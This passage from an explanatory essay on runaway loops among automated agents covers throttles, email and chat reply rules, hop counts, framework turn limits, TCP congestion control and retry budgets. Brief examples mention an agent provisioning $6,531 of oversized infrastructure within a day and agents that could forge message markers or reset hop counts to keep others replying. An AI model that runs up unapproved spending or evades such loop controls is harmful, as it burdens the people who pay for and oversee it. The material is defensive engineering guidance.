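arccos(pi / (2 * k)) / (2 * pi)        for k above about 1.86
```

When the pilot's commands require the control surfaces to move at twice their maximum speed, the surfaces lag by about a tenth of a cycle. At four times, they lag by nearly a fifth, and the lag approaches a quarter as the required speed rises further. The pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's own response add more. If the total reaches half a cycle, each correction pushes the aircraft further in the direction it is already going. A pilot who responds with larger movements makes the lag worse. Such oscillations, with control surfaces at their speed limits, contributed to the crashes of a YF-22 prototype fighter in 1992 and a Saab JAS 39 Gripen in 1993.

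A queue at a gateway can have a similar effect on agents. Suppose a purchasing agent tries to keep 100 parts in stock. The factory uses 10 a minute, and every minute the agent orders whatever is missing. If orders arrive within the minute, the stock stays close to 100. Now suppose a congested gateway holds each order for five minutes and the agent doesn't count orders already on their way. After five minutes, the stock is 50 short and the agent has ordered 150 parts. The late deliveries push the stock up to 230, then it falls back to 50, and the cycle repeats every 26 minutes.

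Here the limit has turned a stable loop into an oscillating one. The agent could avoid this by subtracting outstanding orders from the shortfall. Refusing the order immediately would also help, because the agent would know that it had not gone through. If an operator uses a queue to slow agents down, the agents need to be able to see what is waiting in it.

### A throttle that cuts off the sender

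In 2002, viruses were spreading faster than people could respond, so Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed a "virus throttle", an early design for slowing harmful programs that used a queue to detect them. He observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as it can. A healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently.

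Twycross and Williamson built the throttle described in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). Each computer keeps a list of five machines it has recently contacted and can connect to those without delay. When the list is full, connections to any other machine join a queue, and the throttle releases one destination from it each second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

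The delay makes a short burst of new connections from a legitimate program wait only a few seconds. A fast worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, fills the queue almost immediately. The throttle stopped the real worm Nimda in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got through. A test worm that tried 20 connections a second lasted 5.4 seconds and made five connections. Once the throttle stops a worm, the infected machine's effective gain drops to zero, whereas an ordinary cap would have let the worm continue at one new machine a second.

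The same idea works for the example loop with R = 2. If the gateway suspends the agents' access after 100 refusals, the loop ends at 130 seconds, after about 125 messages. The operator has to decide how many refusals to allow, and over what period, so that the gateway is unlikely to cut off a healthy agent.

The virus throttle doesn't catch every kind of loop. A worm that tries only one new machine a second never builds up a queue. Two agents that write only to each other stay on each other's lists of recent contacts, so the throttle would not have slowed Ash and Flux. Nor would it have slowed the accounting agent if all its calls went to the same few servers. The throttle could also slow an agent that is legitimately searching the web, because such an agent may contact dozens of new sites in a few seconds, much like a worm. Preliminary trials on researchers' computers brought no complaints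 about network speed, but those trials were in 2003 and the traffic came from people, not agents.

Twycross and Williamson also tested what happens when only some computers have the throttle. They released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 machines and repeated each experiment ten times. With no throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same period and had not infected all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it could not spread.

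The throttle limits a computer's outgoing traffic but doesn't protect it from infection. An infected machine without a throttle keeps trying new targets until someone stops it, so a few such machines can eventually reach the rest. It took far fewer throttled machines to reduce the worm's traffic than to reduce its spread. Traffic fell by about a quarter with throttles on 25 percent of machines and by more than half with throttles on 50 percent. An operator who limits only some agents may therefore see a large drop in traffic while a harmful message still reaches almost every agent.

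A central server avoids much of this problem if every message passes through it. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* analysed users' contact lists and found that throttling would greatly reduce the effects of malware that spreads through chat. The throttle would be relatively easy to add at the messaging server. A shared platform for agents could also throttle the messages sent through it, but not those that agents exchange elsewhere.

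Even when throttling works, someone still has to clean the infected machines. Williamson says in IT World Canada's *Time to ‘throttle’ computer viruses* that throttling slows a worm's spread and reduces its impact but doesn't remove it.

### Calculating the damage before someone intervenes

Since a rate limit mostly buys time, its value depends on how soon someone uses that time. If T is the time from the start of the loop until the operator actually cuts it off, and c is the most that one message can cost, then

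```
damage <= (b + r * T) * c
```

The upper bound on a loop's total cost is the token bucket's bound on messages multiplied by the cost per message. It holds for any loop gain, so an operator can use it without knowing how the agents will behave. With several buckets, the operator adds their bounds together.

If someone had stopped the accounting agent after ten minutes, a cap of 60 calls a minute with a burst size of 20 would have limited the charges to about $2,070. This estimate uses the average cost of $3.33 per call, and a strict bound would need the price of the most expensive call. If nobody had noticed for a day, the same cap would have allowed 86,420 calls and a bill of about $288,000, nearly six times the actual loss without a cap.

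A delay of a day is realistic if the operator relies on billing data. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026), Wiggers reports practitioners' warnings that cloud bills lag about a day behind what agents spend. In May 2026, an agent set up $6,531 worth of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours. In another case, attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys and ran up $14,000 in a day, mostly on calls to a language model.

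InfoQ recommends alerts on the actions themselves, such as starting a server or calling a model, because these alerts arrive while the agent is acting. It also advises operators to block the types of server and model that an agent doesn't need. That lowers c, which matters when a handful of calls can start very expensive machines. A spending budget at the gateway can act as early, but only if the gateway adds up the cost itself instead of relying on the bill.

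An operator can also start from an acceptable loss and work backwards. At $3.33 a call, a loss of $1,000 allows 300 calls. A burst size of 20 lets the loop make 20 of those at once, so the other 280 have to last until someone intervenes. If someone steps in after ten minutes, the cap can be 28 calls a minute. If it takes a day, the cap has to be about one call every five minutes, which is too slow for most work.

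T also includes the time a person needs to read an alert, identify the agent and block it, plus any delay before the block takes effect. An automatic cutoff removes most of this time, but, like the virus throttle, it needs a sign that something is wrong. A loop running at the cap produces a steady stream of refusals, which software can count. Ash and Flux would have produced no refusals, and their conversation ran for more than a week before their owner intervened.

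## Adding message markers and reply rules that end loops

A loop between two automatic senders ends as soon as one of them stops replying. Email, chat and other systems had such loops long before language models, so their designers labelled automatic messages and set rules for when a program may reply. These rules depend on the kind of message, not on how often messages arrive, so they can end even an exchange as slow as Ash and Flux's nine-day conversation.

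### Out-of-office replies

Suppose Ann and Ben both set up automatic replies before a holiday, and Ann's last email arrives after Ben has left. Ben's program answers it, Ann's program answers that reply, and the two programs could keep answering each other until Ann or Ben returns.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out an internet standard for preventing this. An automatic reply should carry the header "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied". A scheduled message from a program, such as a nightly report, should carry "auto-generated" instead. Automatic responders should not answer a message with either label, so Ben's reply would be the last.

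The standard also uses the return address, where mail servers report failed deliveries. This can differ from the From address that people see. Automatic replies should go to the return address, and a responder must not reply if that address is empty. Ben's program can therefore leave it empty to discourage an automatic reply.

Neither safeguard works if Ben's program adds no label, ignores Ann's label and replies to the From address. But the standard also recommends sending an absence notice to the same person at most once in seven days. Ann's program would then answer Ben only once, whatever Ben's program did, and the exchange would end after three automatic messages.

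The seven-day rule applies to repeats of the same reply. An agent built on a language model words each reply differently, so the software around it would have to count all its automatic replies to a sender. The limit would also have to be higher, because agents that work together need to exchange more than one message a week.

Other parts of the standard keep one message from triggering many. Each automatic reply should normally go to a single recipient. Programs that answer for a person should also ignore the Reply-To address, because the sender may have set it to a whole mailing list. If 50 members of that list had automatic replies turned on, one reply sent to the list could trigger 50 more.

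### Chat messages that programs must not answer

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early chat system, has two commands for sending text. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) defines PRIVMSG for ordinary messages and NOTICE for messages that no program may answer automatically. The rule is meant to prevent loops between "automatons", a term that already covered chat clients run by an AI. *Internet Relay Chat* (Kalt, 2000), a later version of the standard, keeps the rule.

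A bot that answers questions can send every answer as a NOTICE. A second bot that receives one must not respond, so the exchange ends after a single automatic reply. The rule also applies to servers, which may not return even an error message, so a bot gets no warning when its NOTICE fails to arrive.

One automatic reply is enough for a bot that looks up the weather, but two agents negotiating a price need several.

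### A program that answered itself

Usenet is a network of discussion groups in which a control message can cancel an earlier post. In 1993 Richard Depew wrote ARMM, a program for cancelling posts from sites that allowed anonymous posting. According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the program's test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages. On the night of 30 March, ARMM posted more than 200 messages to a group for Usenet administrators, each triggered by an earlier one.

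Each message added text to the headers of the one before it, until the headers filled several screens. The flood crashed at least one mail system. In *Cancel Messages*, Skirvin (2009) blames a simple spelling error and reports that the program ran for several hours before someone turned it off.

Two hundred messages over several hours is about one a minute on average, so a limit of 60 a minute would probably never have taken effect. A filter for exact duplicates would have failed too, because the subject line and message number changed every time. ARMM could have avoided the loop by putting a fixed label on its own messages and skipping any message with that label.

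### Servers that answer errors with errors

Some loops run between programs that can't tell a request from a reply, such as echo and chargen, two old services for testing networks. Echo sends back whatever it receives, and chargen answers any packet with a string of characters. Both can run over UDP, a protocol that delivers single packets without first checking the sender's address.

An attacker can send one packet to a chargen service with an echo service's address forged as the sender. Chargen replies to echo, echo returns the characters, and chargen replies to those. In 1996 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that such a loop could disable both machines and clog the network between them. It advised operators to turn off both services, since hardly anyone needed them.

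Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) found in *Loopy Hell(ow)* that the problem was much wider. They estimated that about 296,000 servers could take part in endless loops. *Loop DoS*, an announcement from their research centre, CISPA, rounds this to 300,000. About 200,000 of them run three protocols still in common use: DNS, which looks up domain names; NTP, which sets clocks; and TFTP, which transfers files. The rest run six older protocols, including echo and chargen.

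To find the loops, the researchers sent servers messages that should get no answer, such as error reports, and recorded the replies. They then built a graph of which reply would trigger which other reply and searched it for cycles. For the three common protocols, they tested 100 pairs of servers from each cycle by relaying messages between them, stopping each test once more than 25 packets had passed. The total is an estimate, based on the success rates of such tests, of how many servers could loop with a suitable partner, not of loops already running. When CISPA announced the finding in March 2024, it knew of no attack that had used these loops.

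Most of these loops arise when one server answers an error message with another error message. The standards for all three common protocols already prohibit this. TFTP's standard does so explicitly, yet every TFTP loop that Pan and colleagues found consisted of error messages. They also suspect that some NTP loops come from old versions of a clock program whose developers have since fixed the fault.

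Following the rule is harder when the two servers use different protocols. In a local test, a DNS server received a TFTP error, treated it as a malformed request and returned a DNS error. The TFTP server couldn't interpret that either and returned its own error, which continued the loop. Pan and colleagues suggest that servers not reply to malformed messages, although this makes faults harder to diagnose.

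They also propose a check that needs no cooperation from the sender. Every UDP packet includes a port number for the program that sent it. Servers use fixed ports, such as 53 for DNS, while ordinary clients usually pick a temporary one. A DNS server could therefore ignore requests from port 53, because they probably come from another server. This would also block requests from some legitimate software that uses the fixed port.

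Rate limits help less, because an attacker can restart a stopped loop with a single packet. Some servers also answer one packet with dozens or hundreds, which would make a loop grow.

### Counting hops

Internet packets already have a hop limit. Each packet carries a count, every router that forwards it subtracts one, and a router discards the packet when the count reaches zero. This prevents packets from circling forever between misconfigured routers. It didn't stop the loops that Pan and colleagues found, because each reply was a new packet with a fresh count.

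To stop a loop of replies, each reply has to take its count from the message that triggered it, minus one. A message with a count of zero may not trigger any more. If the first message starts with a count of h and no message triggers more than R others, the total number of messages, including the first, is at most

```
1 + R + R^2 + ... + R^h = (R^(h+1) - 1) / (R - 1)
```

R is the largest number of messages that any one message can trigger, whereas the loop gain is the average. When R is 1, the total is h + 1. When R is 3 and h is 5, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

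| Most messages triggered by one message (R) | Total with 5 hops | Total with 10 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 63 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 364 | 88,573 |
| 10 | 111,111 | About 11 billion |

A hop limit works very well on two agents that keep answering each other, since a limit of five hops allows them only six messages. It is much weaker when each agent writes to many others. In that case, the operator should also limit how many agents one message can reach, or set a total budget for the task.

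The hop limit has to allow for the longest legitimate job. Suppose a planning agent asks a specialist, the specialist asks a third agent, and the answers return the same way. That takes four messages, so h must be at least 3. Each follow-up question and its answer add two more hops.

The count can also go up. The IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, considered a draft of the Auto-Submitted header that included a loop count. In an early version the count fell, which left control to the sender, but a revision made it rise so that the recipient could decide when to stop. Moore's final standard doesn't include a count.

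A rising count works better for agents from different companies because each recipient can set its own maximum. With a falling count, everyone else has to accept the sender's starting number, even if a careless sender sets it to 1,000.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

Programs can also affect each other without exchanging messages, as when Wikipedia bots edit pages that other bots have changed. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017) studied cases in which bots reverted each other's edits, restoring earlier versions of pages, and interpreted these mutual reverts as conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) re-examined bots' reverts of one another and found that most were routine work.

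Suppose an editor renames a page, and a bot updates a link to it. A year later another editor restores the old name, and a second bot changes the link back. The second bot has technically reverted the first, but both have done their jobs, and the link will stop changing when people stop renaming the page.

An operator who tries to detect agents undoing each other's work by counting reversals alone would therefore get many false alarms. It helps to check what prompted each change. In the Wikipedia example, a person prompted every change, whereas each price change by the two Amazon booksellers led directly to the next.

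### Events that trigger no agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents automatically when something happens in a code repository. A workflow might start whenever someone opens an issue, which is a request for a fix or a new feature. If its agent then opened another issue, the workflow would start again, and so on without end.

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a simple rule against loops. Nothing the platform's own bot account does can trigger a workflow. The agents have read-only access, and a separate step posts their issues and comments through the bot account. The account itself serves as the marker, so an agent can't omit or overwrite it.

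The rule also blocks useful chains, such as one agent reporting a bug and another fixing it. For those, a workflow has to explicitly assign an agent or start another workflow, and the default maximum for each is one. GitHub explains the default with the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. An operator can raise the maximum to three, but if every run started three more, five rounds would bring the total to 364 runs, including the first.

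A maximum of one keeps such a chain from growing but doesn't end it, since each agent can still start a successor. The default 20-minute timeout doesn't end it either, because it applies to each agent's run separately. GitHub also offers a setting that would end the chain by stopping the workflow from running after a given time, such as 48 hours.

### Turn limits in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the cycle of calling the model, using tools and reading the results. Most major frameworks can limit the number of turns in that cycle. The OpenAI Agents SDK has a setting called max_turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it. LangChain has max_iterations, and according to its documentation, turning the limit off may lead to an infinite loop.

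In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that lack an effective limit. They built IAL-Scan, a program that examines source code without running it. It maps which steps can lead to which others, including hidden steps that the framework adds, and looks for cycles that call models or tools or add to the agent's stored messages. It then checks whether each cycle has a limit that is certain to end it.

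The researchers scanned 6,549 public Python projects. IAL-Scan found 340 suspicious cycles, and a language model narrowed these to 74. Two researchers checked each by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the most common type, with 17 cases, an agent retried a failed step without limit. Another 16 cases had no limit on repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns.

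In one case, a virtual assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA responded to an empty answer from the model by adding the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calling the model again. Nothing limited the number of attempts, and each one made the conversation longer and the next call more expensive.

A loop can also continue because a limit is in the wrong place. Suppose an agent may take ten turns per attempt, and a second agent judges each result and orders another attempt until one passes. Each attempt ends within ten turns, but nothing limits the number of attempts. Hou and colleagues list misplaced limits among the causes of these failures, along with missing or badly set limits. They don't report how many of the 68 cases had a misplaced limit.

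The 47 projects are only about 0.7 percent of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher because IAL-Scan covers only eight frameworks and misses loops that are not visible in the code. It also missed seven failures that the researchers found by checking what other tools had flagged. Results vary between runs because the filtering step uses a language model. Three runs on the same candidates caught 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A confirmed failure means only that nothing in the code is certain to stop the loop, and the agent may never have looped out of control.

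Developers who use such a tool still have to check its results. In all six false alarms, a limit existed in a place IAL-Scan couldn't connect to the loop, such as a framework's default settings.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default limits and apply them to the whole loop. A turn limit normally covers one run of one agent. If every message between two companies' agents starts a new run, the agents could keep replying to each other without either exceeding its own limit. To stop that exchange, the messages themselves need to carry a count.

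### Keeping the marker attached

The simplest way to mark an agent's message is to write "This is an automatic message, please do not reply" in the text. That is unreliable, because the next agent may leave the sentence out of a summary, translate it, or quote it in a message to someone else. Email has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The standard lets automatic replies begin their subject line with "Auto:", but Moore says that software should check the Auto-Submitted header instead of relying on the prefix.

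A marker in a header is safer because the software around the agent can read it and copy it to the next message without involving the model. If agents' messages carried a hop count next to the headers that MCP already requires, a gateway could check it too.

Headers get lost when an agent switches channels. Suppose an agent receives an email with a hop count of 1, posts a question about it in a chat, and a second agent answers by email. The chat has no field for the count, so the second agent's email starts a new count. Similarly, the loop between DNS and TFTP servers continued because neither server could recognise the other's error messages. To preserve the count, the software around each agent has to record which message led to which action and pass the count on in every channel the agent uses.

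It also has to keep the count when the agent waits. An agent might save a note about a message and act on it the next day, when a scheduled job starts. If the count isn't stored with the note, the action looks like the start of a new task. Actions such as editing a file need a count too, because a file change can set off another agent just as a message can.

### Senders that ignore the rules

Message markers work only if programs respect them. Moore warns that the email rules limit the damage from attacks but can't prevent them entirely, partly because senders can easily forge an address. An agent could likewise label its messages as written by a person, or reset the hop count each time. Agents that follow the rules would then keep answering it.

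A recipient can protect itself by keeping its own records, as Ann's program did when it logged that it had already written to Ben. For instance, an agent could send at most 20 automatic replies a day to any one sender, then ask a person whether to continue. This limit works even if the sender removes every marker, but a sender with many accounts could get 20 replies a day on each.

A shared platform can add the markers itself, as GitHub does, and ignore whatever the sender claims. A gateway could do the same with hop counts if it kept a record of the messages it handled. But the platform can identify a sender only by its account, so if an agent logs in with its owner's account, its messages look as if a person wrote them.

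## Getting senders to slow down by themselves

Senders can also slow down on their own when a network or service shows signs of overload. Most internet traffic has worked this way since the late 1980s, with very little enforcement. Agents that share a busy service can use the same methods, but the methods work only if the software sending the requests follows the rules.

### The collapse of 1986

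In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. It was the first of several such collapses. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) showed that the sending computers were making the congestion worse.

These computers used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which still carries most internet data. A TCP sender splits data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. If an acknowledgement doesn't come in time, the sender resends the packet. The rule recommended at the time for how long to wait worked only for loads up to about 30 percent of capacity. Above that, senders began to resend packets that were merely late. The duplicates delayed other packets, which led to more duplicates.

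Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels improved the timing estimate and added exponential backoff, so a sender waits much longer each time it has to resend the same packet. They also gave each sender a congestion window, which limits how many unacknowledged packets it can have in transit. The window starts at one packet and doubles every round trip (the time for a packet to go out and its acknowledgement to return). If an acknowledgement doesn't arrive in time, the sender assumes congestion, because damage in transit rarely destroys packets. It resets the window to one packet, doubles it each round trip until it reaches half its size before the reset, and then adds only one packet per round trip.

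Jacobson tested the window rule with four computers that each sent a megabyte over the same link. Without the rule, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and about a quarter of the link's capacity went to unnecessary copies. With it, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions. The network needed no changes because the only signal the senders used was a missing acknowledgement.

### How two senders reach equal shares

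Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, asked how senders that know nothing about each other could fill a link and still end up with equal shares. In their model, all senders learn from the network only whether the link is overloaded. They concluded that senders should raise their rates by a fixed amount and cut them by a fixed proportion, a rule known as additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

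Suppose two senders transmit at rates of 70 and 20 on a link that can carry 100. Each adds 1 per round, and both halve their rates when the total reaches 100. After five rounds they are at 75 and 25, so they cut their rates to 37.5 and 12.5. From then on they reach the limit every 25 rounds.

| Cut | Rates before | Rates after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 and 25 | 37.5 and 12.5 | 25 |
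| Second | 62.5 and 37.5 | 31.25 and 18.75 | 12.5 |
| Third | 56.25 and 43.75 | 28.1 and 21.9 | 6.25 |
| Fourth | 53.1 and 46.9 | 26.6 and 23.4 | 3.1 |

The gap starts at 50, halves at each cut, and stays the same in between. If both senders subtracted 20 instead of halving, the gap would remain 50. If both raised their rates by the same percentage and then halved them, the faster one would always send 3.5 times as much as the slower one.

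Chiu and Jain measure fairness with an index that equals 1 when all n senders have the same rate and 1/n when one sender has everything:

```
(x1 + x2 + ... + xn)^2 / (n * (x1^2 + x2^2 + ... + xn^2))
```

In the example, the index rises from 0.76 at the start to 0.80 at the first cut and 0.94 at the second. The cuts don't change the index, because halving both rates preserves their ratio. It rises only while the senders are adding to their rates, and the cuts make room for them to keep adding.

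In the example, the cuts also leave an average of about a quarter of the link unused. On a real network, a queue of waiting packets usually keeps the link busy after a cut. A rate limiter that refuses excess requests has no such queue, so agents that followed this rule would leave part of their quota unused.

The model assumes that all senders get the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin call this unrealistic in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (2002). Chiu and Jain acknowledge that senders may not reach equal shares if the signal reaches some of them much later or less often than others. In Jacobson's test of the window rule, two senders got 8 kilobytes a second and two got 4.5, because the receiving computers ran different versions of the software.

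### Why most senders complied

A sender that ignores congestion can gain a lot. MIT's course note *Preparation for Recitation 14* (2009) explains that such a sender can take the capacity that honest senders give up when they slow down. This causes more losses, so the honest senders slow down further and the cheater's share keeps growing.

Few senders did this, largely because TCP is part of the operating system. Jacobson and Karels put their changes into Berkeley Unix, and applications that used its TCP got the new behaviour automatically. In *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, Floyd and Allman (2008) report that connections got roughly equal shares of bandwidth with few if any enforcement mechanisms, because most traffic used TCP and most TCP connections followed its rules. They knew of no reports of frequent congestion collapse.

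The software libraries that agents use to call services could play the same role. If a widely used library waits properly after a refusal, all the agents built on it do too. But a coding agent can write its own script to call a service, and that script may not wait.

### Taking more than an equal share

A user can open several connections to get more capacity without breaking any TCP rule. If one user has nine connections on a link and another has one, the first gets about 90 percent of the capacity. An operator gets more capacity in the same way by running more agents, or by splitting them across accounts if the service gives each account its own quota.

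*TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) models users who choose how many connections to open. If users care only about speed, they all open as many as they can. The link delivers no more data than before, but senders transmit more and more packets that never arrive, and this waste has no upper bound. If sending has a downside for the user, the waste is bounded. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why parallel connections have not caused a collapse.

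Receivers can also cheat, and web browsers have more reason to do so than web servers because they benefit from faster downloads. Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999), in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, showed that a receiver can make an ordinary server send as fast as the receiver likes. For example, it can acknowledge one packet in many small pieces, each of which enlarges the server's window, or acknowledge data before it arrives. Their modification took fewer than 75 lines of code in Linux and worked against all the popular operating systems of the time, although two of them were immune to one trick each.

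Savage and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the server puts a random number in each packet and the receiver has to return the sum of the numbers received so far. A receiver that lies can then only slow its own download. Selfish receivers have no reason to adopt such a check, so one suggestion was to give limited service to those that don't. An agent that adjusts its pace to another agent's reports of finished work is also vulnerable to false reports unless it can verify them.

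Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002), in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, studied what would happen if every sender adjusted its own TCP rules to get the most throughput. They found that the network would still run reasonably efficiently with older versions of TCP and simple router queues, but would become very inefficient with newer versions that recover better from losses. They also found that routers could restore efficiency with a simple mechanism that keeps no records of individual connections.

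Unequal shares can also arise without any cheating. Google's BBR method sets a sender's rate from estimates of the available bandwidth and the round-trip time, whereas older methods such as CUBIC slow down when they lose packets. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) compared how three versions of BBR share a link with these older methods. When routers had little room to queue packets, the third version took close to an equal share and the first took more. When routers could hold long queues, all three versions took less than an equal share. *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024) also found unfair shares in simulations, including some where every connection used BBR. An operator who mixes agents with different backoff rules should therefore measure the share each one gets.

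### Equal shares among connections or people

Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, rejected the goal of equal rates for connections because a connection is only a transfer of information between two programs and has no claim to fair treatment. Sharing capacity by connection is like handing out food in boxes of equal size without checking how many boxes each person takes or how often. Anyone can get more capacity by opening more connections and keeping them open longer.

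Briscoe would hold each person or company responsible for the congestion it causes. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits a second into a line that can carry 450. The line drops a tenth of the traffic, so after half a second the first user has caused 10 kilobits of congestion and the second 15. A user who sends the same amount when the line has spare capacity causes none. If this rule were applied to agents, a batch job would use almost none of its allowance overnight but a lot of it at a busy hour.

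Floyd and Allman offered a separate view, not intended as a rebuttal, in favor of rough equality between connections. They accept that it has many limits and that nobody has settled how to count parallel connections. But this approach needs no special equipment in routers or new payment arrangements between network companies, and it gives every user a reasonable chance of some capacity. They also doubt that the public would accept allocation by willingness to pay.

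Jacobson pointed out in 1988 that senders can keep a network from overloading but can't ensure that they share it fairly, because only the routers where their traffic meets have enough information. A gateway can likewise detect that one agent is taking most of a service's capacity, while each agent can detect only that its own requests are being refused or delayed.

### Waiting before a retry

Programs that call web services also use exponential backoff, usually with a random delay, or jitter, so that they don't all return together. *HiveMind*, the scheduler for coding agents, calculates the wait before retry k, counting from zero, as

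```
min(longest wait, base * 2^k + random number from 0 to base)
```

With a base of one second, the waits are 1 to 2 seconds, then 2 to 3, 4 to 5, 8 to 9, and so on up to the maximum.

The random part never exceeds one second, however long the wait. If a service refuses 100 agents at once and each follows this formula independently, any that are refused every time will make their fourth retry 15 to 19 seconds after the first refusal, and about nine in ten of those retries will fall in the middle two seconds. If each agent instead picked a random wait between zero and eight seconds for that retry, about 12 would arrive per second. The wider range suits large groups of identical agents.

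### Telling callers how much quota is left

Many services already report how much quota a caller has left, but in different formats. Some give the time until the quota resets in seconds, others in milliseconds or as a date. An agent that reads 30,000 milliseconds as seconds would wait more than eight hours instead of half a minute.

Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose a common format through the IETF. Version 11 of the draft, from May 2026, had an expiry date of 24 November 2026. One header describes the service's rules and another gives the caller's current position:

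```
RateLimit-Policy: "burst";q=100;w=60, "daily";q=1000;w=86400
RateLimit: "burst";r=50;t=30
```

The first line allows 100 requests per 60 seconds and 1,000 per day. The second shows that the caller has 50 requests left for the next 30 seconds. An agent could use them all at once or send one every 0.6 seconds.

The draft defines units for requests, bytes of content and simultaneous requests. It has no unit for model tokens, but others could register one. It also distinguishes three reasons for refusing a request: the caller has used up its quota, the service has temporarily lost capacity, or the caller's requests look abnormal. An agent's software could wait in the first two cases and alert a person in the third, since a runaway loop might well look abnormal.

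These numbers are only hints, because a service may refuse a request even if the caller has quota left, and may lower the quota at any time. They can also mislead a caller. Suppose a service allows 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds and a caller has used none of them when ten seconds remain. The header may then show 10,000 requests left and ten seconds until the quota resets. A caller that spread those requests evenly would send 1,000 a second, a hundred times the intended average. Polli and colleagues recommend adding a second limit over a shorter period.

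A reset time can also cause a rush. If everyone's daily quota resets at 18:00, many callers will probably return at that moment. The older Retry-After header, which takes precedence over the reset time when a response contains both, can cause the same problem. To spread out the requests, a service can give different callers different times, and a caller can add a random delay after the stated time.

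The headers have no effect on an agent that ignores them. The draft warns that throttling doesn't stop clients from sending requests, and that servers should always have their own protection against resource exhaustion.

Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, judged the previous version "Not Ready" in January 2026. Pardue wrote that the technical design seemed sound, but that the text was imprecise in places and the rules for adding new parameters needed more work.

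### How retries keep a service overloaded

Retries multiply when several programs in a chain each make their own. Suppose an agent calls a booking service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database that has failed. If each of the three callers makes up to three attempts, the database receives up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls for a single booking. If the language model then calls the booking tool two more times, the total can reach 81. If only the payment service could retry, the database would receive at most three calls, provided the agent and the booking service treated the payment service's error as final.

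The RateLimit draft allows a proxy, a server that passes requests along, to resend a request without informing the client. These retries use up quota that the client still counts as available.

Retries can also keep a service overloaded after the original fault is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and queues up to 500, answering the oldest first. Callers send 80 new requests a second, give up on each attempt after two seconds, and make up to three attempts. This works well until the service freezes for ten seconds and the queue fills up.

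When the service recovers, each request waits five seconds in the queue, so the caller has given up before the answer arrives. Each new request now leads to three attempts, so 80 new requests a second become 240, and the queue stays full even though the service is working at full speed. To empty the queue, callers would have to send fewer than 33 new requests a second, although the service could easily handle 80 before the fault.

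Backoff alone would not end this failure, because it delays the retries without reducing their number. As long as 80 new requests arrive every second, each still leads to three attempts. Backoff works better with an agent that makes one call at a time, because waiting to retry also delays everything the agent would have sent afterwards. TCP has the same advantage, since a sender with a full window can't send new packets until it receives an acknowledgement.

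A retry budget limits retries to a fraction of new requests. With a budget of 10 percent, callers in the example would make at most 88 attempts a second. The queue would shrink by 12 requests a second and fall below 200 after about 25 seconds. Answers would then start arriving in time again. A client can enforce this budget with a small token bucket that gains a tenth of a token with each new request and loses a whole token with each retry.

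Budgets also work well in chains. If each of the three callers in the booking example could add only 10 percent, the database would receive at most about 1.33 times its normal load over the long run, instead of 27 times. However, most requests fail after one attempt during an outage, so an agent's software has to be able to save its work and resume later.

The service can help by discarding requests whose callers have already given up. It could also refuse new requests once the queue reaches 200, because it would answer them too late.

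### TCP's rule for coding agents

*HiveMind* describes 11 coding agents that started at once on a single access key in April 2026. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 model tokens each. The paper concludes that the service had enough capacity for all 11 and that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

The scheduler is a proxy on the user's own computer that passes on all the agents' calls, so the agents need no changes. It limits the number of calls in progress with a rule adapted from TCP. While the average response time stays within a target, such as three seconds for Anthropic's models, the proxy raises the limit by 0.5 at each update, up to a maximum. If responses become too slow or a call fails, it halves the limit. After a cut from four calls to two, the limit takes four increases to return to four.

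All the agents share this one limit, so the rule doesn't have to divide it equally among them. A separate queue orders their calls by priority and then by expected cost. Two copies of the proxy on different computers would still compete if they used the same key, and the developers have not yet tested a shared version at scale.

The proxy also retries failed calls itself, using the backoff formula above, and the agent receives only a slower response. If at least half of the last 20 or so calls have failed, a circuit breaker stops all calls for ten seconds and then lets one through as a test. Normal service resumes only if that call succeeds.

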